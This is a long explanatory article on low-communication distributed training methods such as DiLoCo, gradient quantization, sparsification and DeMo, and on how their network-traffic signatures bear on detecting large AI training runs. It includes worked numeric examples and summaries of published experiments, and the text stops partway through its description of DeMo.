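# Low-communication distributed training and the detection of large AI training runs from network traffic

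## Why training fills the network, and what an observer can measure

Low-communication distributed training is a family of methods for training one AI model on groups of chips that exchange little data, or exchange it rarely. Developers of large models ordinarily put thousands of chips in one building and join them with very fast links, because the chips have to share their results every few seconds for weeks. The resulting traffic is so heavy and regular that an observer might recognise it without being able to read it, and several proposals for checking who is training large models depend on that possibility. Low-communication methods make the traffic harder to recognise, but how much harder depends on what ordinary training traffic looks like.

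### What the chips send one another

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts those numbers. The chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong the predictions were, and work backwards to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. These values are called gradients. There is one for every parameter, so a full set is about as large as the model. The chips then use the gradients to update the parameters, which completes one step, and start on the next batch. One batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, would hold about 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, according to *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on training traffic (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

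A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and gradients and other working data often raise the memory needed for training to between four and ten times the size of the model. No single chip can train a model this large, so engineers split the work across chips, usually in three ways at once.

Data parallelism uses several replicas, each a full copy of the model on its own group of closely connected chips. Each replica computes gradients on a different share of the batch. The replicas then average their gradients through an all-reduce, an operation that combines values from all participants and gives each of them the result. All replicas apply the same update, so they remain identical. Pipeline parallelism splits the model into consecutive blocks of layers. The chips holding one block pass their intermediate results, or activations, to the chips holding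 the next, and the corresponding gradients return along the same path. Tensor parallelism splits the layers themselves. Several chips each compute part of the same multiplication and must combine the parts before any of them can continue.

Avesani and colleagues calculate the traffic for a small model with 128 million parameters and 12 layers, spread over eight chips that process 32 text sequences at a time.

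| Form of parallelism | What moves | Size in the example | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for every parameter | 256 MB | Once per step |
| Pipeline | Activations forward, their gradients back | 50 MB in each direction | Once per group of 32 sequences, at each boundary between blocks |
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | 50 MB | Four times per layer, at intervals of 1.5 to 3 milliseconds |

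Gradient traffic grows with the number of parameters, while the size of a pipeline transfer grows with the amount of text being processed. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) gives that size as the number of sequences, times their length in tokens, times the width of the model (how many numbers represent one token), times the bytes per number. One sequence of 2,048 tokens in a model 8,192 numbers wide comes to about 34 MB at two bytes per number. Mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only a few of many sub-networks, add more traffic because the chips must send each token's numbers to the chosen sub-networks and then fetch the results.

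### Which links carry the traffic

Tensor parallelism leaves only a millisecond or two between exchanges, so engineers normally keep it inside one server, where the links are fastest. In a server of the A100 generation, NVIDIA's NVLink moves about 600 GB per second between chips, against roughly 32 GB per second over the general-purpose PCIe connection, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026). Links between servers at one site (a single physical location with AI chips) are slower, though often above 400 Gbit/s, or 50 GB per second, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Pipeline and data-parallel traffic mostly runs over these links. Long-distance fibre, which an operator has to lease or lay, connects separate sites. Ordinary internet connections are the slowest, with a typical upload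 speed of about 60 Mbit/s, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development.

Most of the traffic stays inside the server. *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) modelled several ways of dividing up a very large model, and the share that stayed inside ranged from 80 to more than 95 percent. Network switches do not carry this internal traffic, and Avesani and colleagues note that inspecting it directly takes specialised hardware, whereas standard tools can capture traffic between servers on an Ethernet network. An observer can therefore measure mainly the pipeline and data-parallel traffic. Between sites, there is usually only the data-parallel exchange, because it happens least often and tolerates delay best.

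### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the contents of a transfer, whether gradients, parameters or text, but the transfer itself remains visible because network equipment needs addresses to deliver the data and the data occupy the line for a certain time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use this distinction to separate two kinds of monitoring. Limits on bandwidth need only the amount and rate of communication, so they work on encrypted data, while network taps typically collect the contents for analysis. A workload's traffic signature consists of the five features that remain visible despite encryption: volume, peak rate, regularity, direction and endpoints.

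Volume is the total amount of data sent over some period. A replica that sends 200 GB every ten seconds sends about 1.7 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

The peak rate is the highest rate within a cycle, and it can be well above the average because chips tend to compute for a while and then send everything as fast as the link permits. When Avesani and colleagues trained a small model on seven servers with 10 Gbit/s links, the gradient exchange took 340 milliseconds of a 1,390-millisecond step, or about a quarter of the cycle. *Generative AI in Data Center Networking* (2024) describes network cards that run at full capacity for seconds or tens of seconds, while ordinary cloud computing uses less than 20 percent of capacity on average and changes from hour to hour. Other accounts describe bursts lasting milliseconds. These descriptions can both be right, because the length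 of a burst depends on how many ports share the transfer. Sending 200 GB takes four seconds through a single 400 Gbit/s port and about 30 milliseconds through 128 of them. A monitor that takes a reading every few seconds will miss the short bursts and record a rate close to the average.

Training traffic is regular because training repeats nearly identical steps. *HyGra* (2026), a paper on simulating data center networks, describes the traffic as a cycle of short unsettled phases and steady ones in which the flows are periodic and much alike. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) describes a simulator that skips every event in the steady phases and assumes a constant rate instead. Its simulation of a GPT model ran 120 times faster, and its estimates of how long each transfer took were off by only 1 percent on average,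 which suggests that the steady phases are predictable. Real networks have faults and congestion that a simulation may leave out, so live traffic is probably less predictable.

The direction of traffic helps distinguish a gradient exchange from other large transfers. Each replica in a gradient exchange sends about as much data as it receives, whereas copying a finished model onto a set of chips moves data one way.

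Endpoints are the addresses at either end of a connection. A server in a training run opens very few connections and sends very large flows over them, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). It also exchanges data with the same servers throughout, since engineers fix the division of work when the run begins.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses such features to find out why customers' training jobs are running slowly on a cloud platform where the provider cannot look into the jobs. Researchers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong built it. The tool takes a list of transfers from the network switches, with the start time, two addresses, size and duration of each. It first groups all chips that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy the same servers, because the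 switches do not carry traffic inside servers. It then finds the boundaries between training steps from the gaps between transfers, which are short within a step and longer between steps. Finally, it infers that a pair of chips is doing pipeline work if all their transfers within a step are the same size, and exchanging gradients if the transfers have several sizes.

From one minute of records, the tool picked out 19 separate training jobs among 2,880 chips. On five jobs of 1,024 chips each, it classified every communicating pair correctly, and in a further test its reconstructed timeline of a job was within 0.3 percent of the job's own logs. It did all this without the contents of any transfer. But the provider knew which chips sat in which server, and the customers had no reason to disguise anything. The platform was also a training platform, so Jiang and colleagues showed that one can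 separate and map training jobs, which is easier than telling training from everything else a chip might do. Their records came from switches inside the data center, whereas someone watching a cable between two sites may see only two gateways and the total flow between them.

### One operator with several sites, or many contributors

A training run can be spread over long distances in two different ways, which writers often confuse. In multi-site training, one operator trains a model across several of its own sites. In decentralized training, many independent parties contribute the chips. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue for keeping the two apart, though they call the first "distributed". The terms are not yet settled. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* uses "decentralized" for a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen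 sites thousands of kilometres apart, which is multi-site training as defined here.

Companies train models across multiple sites mostly to get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs of 2025 used well above 100 megawatts, and they cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain in one place. They give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples of models trained in more than one data center, although neither company has said how far apart the buildings were. Connecting the sites is expensive. In Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel says Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centers.

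The standard example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The network signature of a decentralized run differs from that of a multi-site operator in nearly every part. A multi-site operator has very large flows between a handful of endpoints, often on private lines, while a decentralized run has many endpoints with low-bandwidth connections over the public internet, and participants can join or leave during the run.

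### How much one replica sends

The average rate at which one replica sends data to the others follows from four quantities:

average rate = N × b / (H × t)

Here N is the number of parameters, b the number of bytes per parameter in the exchange, H the number of steps a replica takes between exchanges (the synchronization interval), and t the duration of a step in seconds. In ordinary data-parallel training, H is 1. DiLoCo, the best-known low-communication method, works by raising H.

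If a model has 100 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients (two bytes each), and replicas exchange gradients at every step, each replica sends 100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 GB per step. With ten-second steps, that averages 20 GB per second, or 160 Gbit/s.

The formula does not include the number of chips in the replica or the amount of text it processes. A replica that processes twice as much text before each exchange still sends 200 GB, but the step takes longer, so the average rate falls. If the replica consists of 128 chips, its 160 Gbit/s come to 1.25 Gbit/s per chip, a small fraction of the 400 Gbit/s available inside a data center. On a line between two cities, however, 160 Gbit/s is a substantial load. A site that holds several replicas can reduce this load by averaging their gradients locally and sending one combined set to the other sites.

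The type of all-reduce changes the result by up to a factor of two. If a central server collects the gradients and returns the average, each replica sends one full set and receives one, so the formula holds. Large runs more often use a ring. Each of p replicas cuts its gradients into p pieces and passes pieces to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on, until every replica holds one fully summed piece. These pieces then go round the ring once more so that every replica has the full set. Each replica sends 2(p − 1)/p sets in total, which is one with two replicas, 1.75 with eight, and nearly two with many. In the example, the rate therefore lies between 160 and just under 320 Gbit/s. Some operators save memory by spreading the parameters as well as the gradients over all chips. The chips then have to fetch the missing parameters during each step, which raises the volume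 to about 1.5 times that of standard data parallelism, according to Avesani and colleagues.

A slower line lengthens t but does not make training impossible. At 100 Gbit/s, sending the 200 GB takes 16 seconds, so exchanges could not come more often than that, even if the chips kept computing while they sent. At 60 Mbit/s, a typical internet upload speed, one exchange would take more than seven hours. Epoch AI estimates that if each exchange over such a connection had to finish within ten minutes, a model with 32-bit gradients could have at most about 600 million parameters. This agrees with the formula after allowing for the factor of two.

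### Training against inference

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, uses the same chips as training and much of the same arithmetic, and it can also fill the links inside a replica. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) found that tensor parallelism, which needs two all-reduces per layer for every new token, produced the most traffic, and pipeline parallelism the least. Traffic inside a server therefore does not reliably show whether a model is being trained or used for inference.

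Training and serving a model differ in the traffic between replicas. Two copies of a finished model that serve different customers don't need to exchange data with each other. Each receives and produces text, which is tiny compared with the gradients that training replicas exchange.

In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated this traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At every training step, a replica would have to send and receive a full set of gradients, which is about 1.3 TB at 16 bits. With ten-second steps, that is about 134 GB per second in each direction. For inference they assume a group of 72 chips, 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token, which gives about 1.4 MB per second. Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much bandwidth. The step time is an order-of-magnitude guess and the token rate is towards the upper end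 of what current hardware achieves, so only the order of magnitude of this ratio deserves much trust. They found a gap of about the same size in small-scale measurements.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had earlier made the same comparison for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found a much wider gap. Its figures are 131 GB per second in each direction for training and 85 KB per second for inference on a group of 128 chips, a ratio of 1.5 million. The two estimates have almost equal training figures but differ in inference speed. The older one uses about 300 tokens per second per chip, and the newer one uses 10,000. Faster inference moves more text in and out of each group, so the gap between training and inference traffic depends on inference speed. On these two estimates, it has narrowed by a factor of about 16.

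Inference also briefly resembles training when a model is loaded onto the chips. At 16 bits, DeepSeek-R1 is as large as one set of its own gradients, so a monitor that counted bytes over a few seconds could not distinguish loading the model from exchanging gradients. But loading sends data in only one direction and does not repeat ten seconds later.

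## Synchronizing less often: local training and DiLoCo

The simplest way to lower the average data rate between replicas is to raise the synchronization interval, H. Each replica trains alone on its own share of the data, and the replicas combine their results at the end of each interval. Because they learn slightly different things between synchronizations, the combined model is usually a little worse than if they had synchronized at every step. This loss of quality limits how far an operator can raise H and how many replicas it can use.

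### From local SGD to DiLoCo

Researchers have invented this idea several times. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1993 paper on training neural networks in parallel. It is now usually called local SGD, short for local stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent is the basic training rule that moves every parameter a small distance against its gradient. In local SGD, each replica takes H of these steps on its own, and then all replicas replace their parameters with the average. Brendan McMahan and colleagues published much the same procedure in 2017 as federated averaging, which they used to train a model on many people's phones without collecting the data stored there.

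Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that local SGD can learn as fast as ordinary training while cutting the number of exchanges by a factor of up to √T, where T is the total number of steps. A run of 10,000 steps could then need as few as 100 exchanges instead of 10,000. The proof covers convex problems, where the error has a single valley, so it is only a guide for language models, whose training is not convex. Most studies before 2023 still exchanged at least every 20 steps, and a 2021 study of image recognition by Ortiz and colleagues concluded that local SGD had trouble at scale.

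Around 2020, researchers in federated learning added a second, outer optimizer (an optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). They treated the replicas' average change over a round as a gradient and passed it to this outer optimizer, instead of just averaging the replicas. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses this method with inner and outer optimizers that suit language models, and each replica takes hundreds of local steps (H) per round.

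### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, give the algorithm in full. One round with M replicas goes as follows.

1. Every replica starts from the same shared parameters, θ_old.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data. At each step it draws a batch, computes the gradients and applies AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, which uses running averages of each parameter's past gradients to set the size of its next step. Replica m ends up with parameters θ_m.
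3. Each replica computes its pseudo-gradient, Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m. This has one number per parameter, so it is as large as a full set of gradients.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients through an all-reduce, which gives each of them Δ. They communicate at no other point in the round.
5. The outer optimizer, SGD with Nesterov momentum, updates the shared parameters:

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

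θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Here v is the momentum, a running total of past pseudo-gradients that gives older ones less and less weight. μ sets how much of the total carries over to the next round, and η is the outer learning rate. Douillard and colleagues used μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. All replicas begin the next round from θ_new.

Suppose a parameter starts the first round at 1.00, and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. The outer optimizer instead subtracts 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.106, which moves the parameter to 0.894, further than either replica did. If later rounds kept producing the same average, the momentum would build up until each round moved the parameter by 0.56, seven times the average pseudo-gradient.

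With η = 1 and μ = 0, the outer update gives exactly the average of the replicas, as in federated averaging. If H is also 1 and the inner optimizer is plain SGD, the result is ordinary data-parallel training.

AdamW's running averages stay inside each replica. Douillard and colleagues tried exchanging them too, which tripled the traffic without improving the model significantly.

### Why replicas drift apart, and why momentum helps

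Each replica trains on different text, so its gradients differ slightly from those of the others. In ordinary training, the replicas average their gradients before each parameter update. A DiLoCo replica instead updates its parameters using only its own gradients, then computes the next gradients from those updated parameters. After a few hundred steps, the replicas have different parameters, and averaging them doesn't give the same result as averaging the gradients at every step.

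Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, give the standard bound on the remaining error for convex problems. After R rounds of H steps on M replicas, it is at most on the order of

L D² / (R H) + σ D / √(M R H) + (L σ² D⁴)^(1/3) / (H^(1/3) R^(2/3))

D is the distance from the starting point to the best solution, σ is the amount of noise in the gradients, and L is a measure of how sharply the error surface curves. The first two terms depend on R and H only through their product, the total number of steps, so they would be the same if the replicas exchanged gradients at every step. The last term comes from drift. For a fixed total number of steps, it grows with the cube root of H, so going from H = 1 to H = 100 makes it about 4.6 times larger. It is zero when the gradients have no noise.

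Momentum helps because the noise in the pseudo-gradients changes from round to round. This noise comes from the particular text each replica read, so it points in different directions in different rounds and much of it cancels in the running total, while the part of the pseudo-gradient that is consistent across rounds accumulates. Khaled and colleagues proved that with a Nesterov outer optimizer, the drift terms shrink faster as the number of rounds grows. Their proof assumes plain SGD inside each replica, so it doesn't strictly cover DiLoCo. But their experiments on language models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters did use AdamW, and Nesterov momentum consistently beat plain averaging.

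Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, measured how much difference momentum makes. They used a 178-million-parameter model, H = 30 and the same total computation in every run. With eight replicas, the final loss (the average prediction error, which training tries to reduce) was 3.8 percent higher than in data-parallel training without momentum, and 2.4 percent higher with it. With 128 replicas, the figures were 25 and 16.5 percent. In both cases, momentum removed about a third of the increase in loss.

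The replicas still move in related directions, however. Douillard and colleagues found that pseudo-gradients from different replicas were more alike when H was larger, up to the 1,000 steps they tested. They suspect that a long stretch of training averages out the noise of individual batches. This may be why DiLoCo tolerates a much larger H than earlier work had suggested.

### The original experiment

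In their main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, they copied the model to eight replicas and trained each for another 64,000 steps with H = 500, so the replicas exchanged data only 128 times. The machines were not necessarily in the same region, and a central server performed the outer update.

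The DiLoCo paper measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each point in a text, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Data-parallel training with the same amount of data and computation reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. A single replica with an eighth of the computation reached 16.23. The best result, 14.72, came from a run with eight times as many sequential steps, which took eight times as long.

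The comparison with data-parallel training probably makes DiLoCo look better than it should. The data-parallel run used batches eight times the normal size, and Douillard and colleagues tuned the outer optimizer but left the inner settings unchanged. Charles and colleagues later found that data-parallel training gets worse quickly as batches grow, whereas DiLoCo hardly gets worse.

In other runs from the same study, going from H = 50 to H = 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. When each replica had a 50 percent chance of missing any given exchange, perplexity rose by 2.1 percent. Adding replicas improved the model, but the gains nearly stopped after eight. Going from 8 to 64 replicas lowered perplexity by about 0.1, even though the larger run used eight times as much data and computation.

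### How the penalty changes with model size and replica count

The DiLoCo models of 2023 were about a thousand times smaller than the largest language models then, and nobody knew whether drift would get better or worse with size. To find out, Charles and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter, with one, two, four or eight replicas and H = 30. The total amount of training data was the same for any number of replicas, and the replicas split each batch among them. The team tuned the settings separately for each case, fitted curves to the results, and used the curves to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

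This table gives the difference in loss from data-parallel training. A positive number means that DiLoCo did worse.

| Model size | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

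The penalty grows with the number of replicas and, up to 2.4 billion parameters, shrinks as the model gets larger. Loss falls slowly as models grow, so even a small percentage difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in computation. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to data-parallel training, a model about 11 percent smaller would have a loss 1.1 percent higher. Training that smaller model with data parallelism, also on 20 tokens per parameter, would take about a fifth less computation. So an operator who spreads a 2.4-billion-parameter run over eight replicas loses roughly a fifth of the computing power.

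DiLoCo with one replica saves no communication, yet it beats data-parallel training at every size in the table. Its advantage must come from the outer momentum, which an operator with a single data center could also use. Comparing eight replicas with one is therefore a stricter test of how much separation hurts training, and at 2.4 billion parameters that gap is 1.5 percent.

The trend with size is also less certain than the curves suggest. The extended curve for four replicas crosses the data-parallel curve at around 4 billion parameters, but the 10-billion-parameter model trained with four replicas was still 0.29 percent behind data-parallel training, about the same as at 2.4 billion. The predicted settings may not have been quite right for that run. Either way, the evidence that the penalty vanishes in large models is good for two replicas and weak for more.

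Charles and colleagues also varied H from 1 to 300. The loss was highest at H = 1. Among the larger values, it rose slowly with H, and more slowly in larger models.

### More replicas and longer intervals

Horoi and colleagues used many more replicas, though with small models. They compared DiLoCo at H = 30 with data-parallel training, keeping total computation fixed.

| Model size | 8 replicas | 64 replicas | 128 replicas |
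|---|---|---|---|
| 178 million | +2.4% | +10.9% | +16.5% |
| 512 million | +1.6% | +8.7% | not tested |

The penalty is again smaller for the larger model, but at 64 replicas it is large for both. Judging by the difference in loss between the two sizes in data-parallel training, a 16.5 percent penalty is roughly equivalent to using a model one-sixth as large. By contrast, extra replicas brought small gains in the 2023 experiment, where each one added computation. Horoi and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation among more replicas, which is closer to the choice an operator faces when deciding how finely to split a given stock of chips.

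Raising H increased the penalty less than adding replicas did. With eight replicas and the 178-million-parameter model, the penalty rose from 2.4 percent at H = 30 to 2.6 percent at 60, 3.3 percent at 120 and 4.4 percent at 240. Communicating one-eighth as often therefore added two percentage points, while going from 8 to 128 replicas added fourteen. On this evidence, a run with a few large replicas that rarely communicate will do better than one with many small replicas.

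Horoi and colleagues think much of the penalty comes from interference. When the replicas average their pseudo-gradients, a few directions of change become much stronger than the rest and dominate the update. Their remedy, IsoLoCo, makes all directions in each layer's averaged update equally strong before the outer optimizer applies it. This reduced the penalty at 128 replicas from 16.5 to 9.7 percent. In a separate test, weakening only the strongest directions gave nearly all of the benefit. IsoLoCo adjusts the average after the replicas' exchange, so it doesn't change the traffic. If such methods work in large models, operators could use more replicas without sending more data.

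### The nanochat replication

Most studies of DiLoCo measure only the loss of the base model, before the further training that turns it into a chatbot. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (November 2025), Acker, Becker and colleagues followed a model through the whole process, using nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's compact program for training a small ChatGPT-like model. Their model had about 550 million parameters and eight replicas, with H = 100 for the base model and H = 30 for the later stages.

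The DiLoCo base model scored 0.179 on CORE, which combines several benchmarks, against 0.207 for the data-parallel one. The gap became much wider after both models were trained on dialogues and example answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the data-parallel model scored 33 percent and the DiLoCo model 25 percent, which is what guessing among four answers would give. On ChatCORE, a combined score for chat models, the data-parallel model got 0.119 and the DiLoCo model 0.016. Acker and colleagues then ran the later stages on the DiLoCo base model in the ordinary data-parallel way, but it still scored only 0.014 on ChatCORE. They concluded that drift had damaged the model's internal representations in a way that later training could not repair.

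This would be a serious obstacle if it were true of DiLoCo in general, because hardly anyone wants a base model that can't be fine-tuned. But the base model in this experiment was already much worse than it should have been. Acker and colleagues report a loss 0.15 to 0.20 above the data-parallel run, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for the same model size and number of replicas. The longer interval can't explain much of the difference, since raising H from 30 to 120 added only 0.026 in tests by Horoi and colleagues. Acker and colleagues took their interval and outer settings from experiments with AdamW alone, but nanochat also uses Muon, a newer inner optimizer. Poor tuning or a fault in the code seems at least as likely a cause as irreparable drift.

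The result still shows a gap in the evidence, because Charles and colleagues tested their models without fine-tuning. They found no collapse on three standard benchmarks. Finding out whether DiLoCo itself causes the damage would require repeating the nanochat experiment with a base model whose loss matches the scaling laws.

### Average rate and peak rate

In the earlier example, each replica of the 100-billion-parameter model sends 200 GB at every ten-second step. With DiLoCo at H = 100, each replica sends the same amount only once every 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

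| | H = 1 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Data per exchange | 200 GB | 200 GB |
| Time between exchanges | 10 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| Average rate | 160 Gbit/s | 1.6 Gbit/s |
| Volume per day | 1.7 petabytes | 17 terabytes |
| Peak rate through a 400 Gbit/s port | 400 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s |

The average rate falls by a factor of 100, but the peak rate does not change. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also makes this distinction. A 400 Gbit/s port would run at full capacity for four seconds and then sit idle for more than 15 minutes, so an hourly average would hide the burst.

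The operator can also use a slower line, which caps the peak at that line's speed. At 10 Gbit/s, the exchange takes 160 seconds. If the chips wait for it, they are idle about 14 percent of the time. Charles and colleagues simulated this trade-off for a 405-billion-parameter model with 26-second steps. To keep the chips computing at least half the time, data-parallel training needed a link of 126.5 Gbit/s between sites. DiLoCo needed 2 Gbit/s at H = 100 and 0.7 Gbit/s at H = 300.

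DiLoCo therefore mainly changes two of the five features of the traffic signature, volume and regularity. The exchange still goes both ways in equal amounts and connects the same endpoints, but it recurs every 17 minutes instead of every ten seconds. A one-minute record, which was enough for the LLMPrism tool to map ordinary training jobs, would miss the exchange more than nine times out of ten. The interval can also vary. *AutoLoCo* (2026) describes a method that varies it between 250 and 750 steps during a run, and *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) describes one that lets it range from 128 to 512 steps so that training doesn't disturb other work on the same chips.

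This applies only to traffic between replicas. Inside each replica, the chips still exchange gradients and activations at every training step, so an observer with access to the network inside the building would see much the same pattern as in ordinary training.

### What each replica has to hold

DiLoCo works only if every replica can hold and train the whole model. A site with too few chips for that can't take part on its own, no matter how good its connection is.

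DiLoCo also needs more memory. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), which presents a version of DiLoCo with a lower peak rate, counts what each replica has to store. Ordinary training with AdamW stores each parameter and two running averages, or three numbers per parameter. DiLoCo adds the shared parameters from the last exchange and the outer momentum, which makes five, or about two-thirds more. At four bytes per number, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 TB instead of 1.2 TB, which takes at least 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each instead of 15, before counting gradients and activations.

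A replica can avoid the extra chips because it needs the two additional sets only during the outer update. It can keep them in its servers' ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than the chips' own memory, and load them when the exchange is due. The other three sets must stay in the chips' memory because every inner step uses them, so the size of the model still sets a minimum number of chips per replica.

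## Sending fewer bits: quantization, sparsification, DeMo and DisTrO

DiLoCo sends data less often, but each exchange still contains one number for every parameter, usually at 16 or 32 bits. An operator can also make each exchange smaller by using fewer bits for each number (quantization) or by sending only some of the numbers (sparsification). Both lower b, the bytes per parameter in the formula for the average rate. Developers have reported 85-, 146-, 357- and 857-fold savings with such methods, but these figures measure different things, and some came with a noticeably worse model.

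### Fewer bits per number

Quantization replaces each number with a nearby entry from a short list, so the sender can transmit only the entry's position in the list. Suppose a replica has to send 0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. With two bits per number, the list can hold four entries, such as −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The other replicas receive 0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. The message shrinks from 80 bits (at 16 bits per number) to 10, with errors of up to 0.15.

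A list works better when its entries are fitted to the data. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) makes each entry the average of the values it replaces. In this example, the other replicas would receive 0.9, −0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and −0.15. The sender has to include the list, but it adds little to a message with millions of numbers.

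Pseudo-gradients tolerate a lot of rounding. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), which describes an open-source version of DiLoCo, found no noticeable loss of quality from 16-bit exchanges, and INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits. Douillard and colleagues used 4 bits in their streaming version of DiLoCo. One bit holds the sign and three hold an exponent, which leaves none for the digits of the number, so the format can express only powers of two, in at most eight sizes. In the earlier example of a DiLoCo round, two replicas had pseudo-gradients of 0.10 and 0.06. This format rounds them to 0.125 and 0.0625, which makes their average 0.094 instead of 0.08.

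Rounding can make a single value off by as much as a third, yet a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens reached the same loss (2.45) as ordinary data-parallel training. That run had only two replicas. The rounding errors probably largely cancel out over many parameters and rounds.

Douillard and colleagues have the replicas convert the values back to 32 bits before adding them, for stability. If the sum also had to fit into four bits, 0.125 plus 0.016 would round back to 0.125, and the smaller contribution would be lost. A ring all-reduce can't get the full saving in traffic, because its replicas pass on partial sums, which four bits can't hold accurately. To get the full saving, replicas have to exchange their original values.

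*GeoFP8* (2026) describes a method that expresses gradients in a different coordinate system before rounding them to 8 bits, so that the rounding does less damage. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) avoid rounding in *ZipCCL*. They found that gradients, activations and parameters follow a nearly Gaussian distribution, which makes the exponents predictable enough to store in fewer bits. The receiver recovers every number exactly, so the compression can't make the model worse. But exponents take up only half of each number in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, so shortening them cuts traffic by less than half.

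### Sending only the largest values

Top-k sparsification sends the k values furthest from zero and treats the rest as zero. Deep Gradient Compression, a 2017 method, could leave out 99.9 percent of gradient values with little effect on the model, according to *From $O(mn)$ to $O(r^2)$* (2026). Discarding the unsent values would not work, because a parameter with small but steady gradients would never be updated. Most methods therefore use error feedback, in which each replica stores the values it did not send and adds them to the next round's values.

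In this example, a replica has five parameters and sends two values per round.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: pseudo-gradient | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Sent | 0.9 | – | 0.4 | – | – |
| Stored | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Round 2: new pseudo-gradient | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.3 |
| New plus stored | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 | −0.5 |
| Sent | – | – | – | 0.55 | −0.5 |
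| Stored | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth parameter's change was too small to send on its own in either round, so the replica sent the sum of the two changes, 0.55, in round 2. Without error feedback, the replica would have sent 0.3 and −0.3 for the third and fifth parameters in round 2, and nothing for the fourth in either round.

The receiver also has to know which parameter each value belongs to. Sarfi and colleagues cut each matrix into blocks of 4,096 values, so a position within a block takes 12 bits. If each value takes two bits, positions make up six-sevenths of the message. With a more efficient code, they reduced each position to between 5.6 and 8.9 bits, depending on how many values per block the replica sends.

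Sparse messages are also harder to combine. An all-reduce is efficient for full sets of gradients because their sum is no larger than one set. But if each replica picks different parameters, the sum has more entries than any single message. Replicas therefore usually download every other replica's message and add them locally, so the download grows with the number of replicas even though the upload stays small.

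### DeMo

DeMo (decoupled momentum optimization) applies sparsification at every step instead of only after a long interval (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024).

1. Each replica computes its gradients and adds them to its own momentum. The replicas don't average their gradients, so each one's momentum is different.
2. The replica cuts each matrix of momentum values into blocks of 64 × 64 and applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. This rewrites the 4,096 values in a block as 4,096 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern.
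3. It sends the k largest coefficients in each block, along with their positions.
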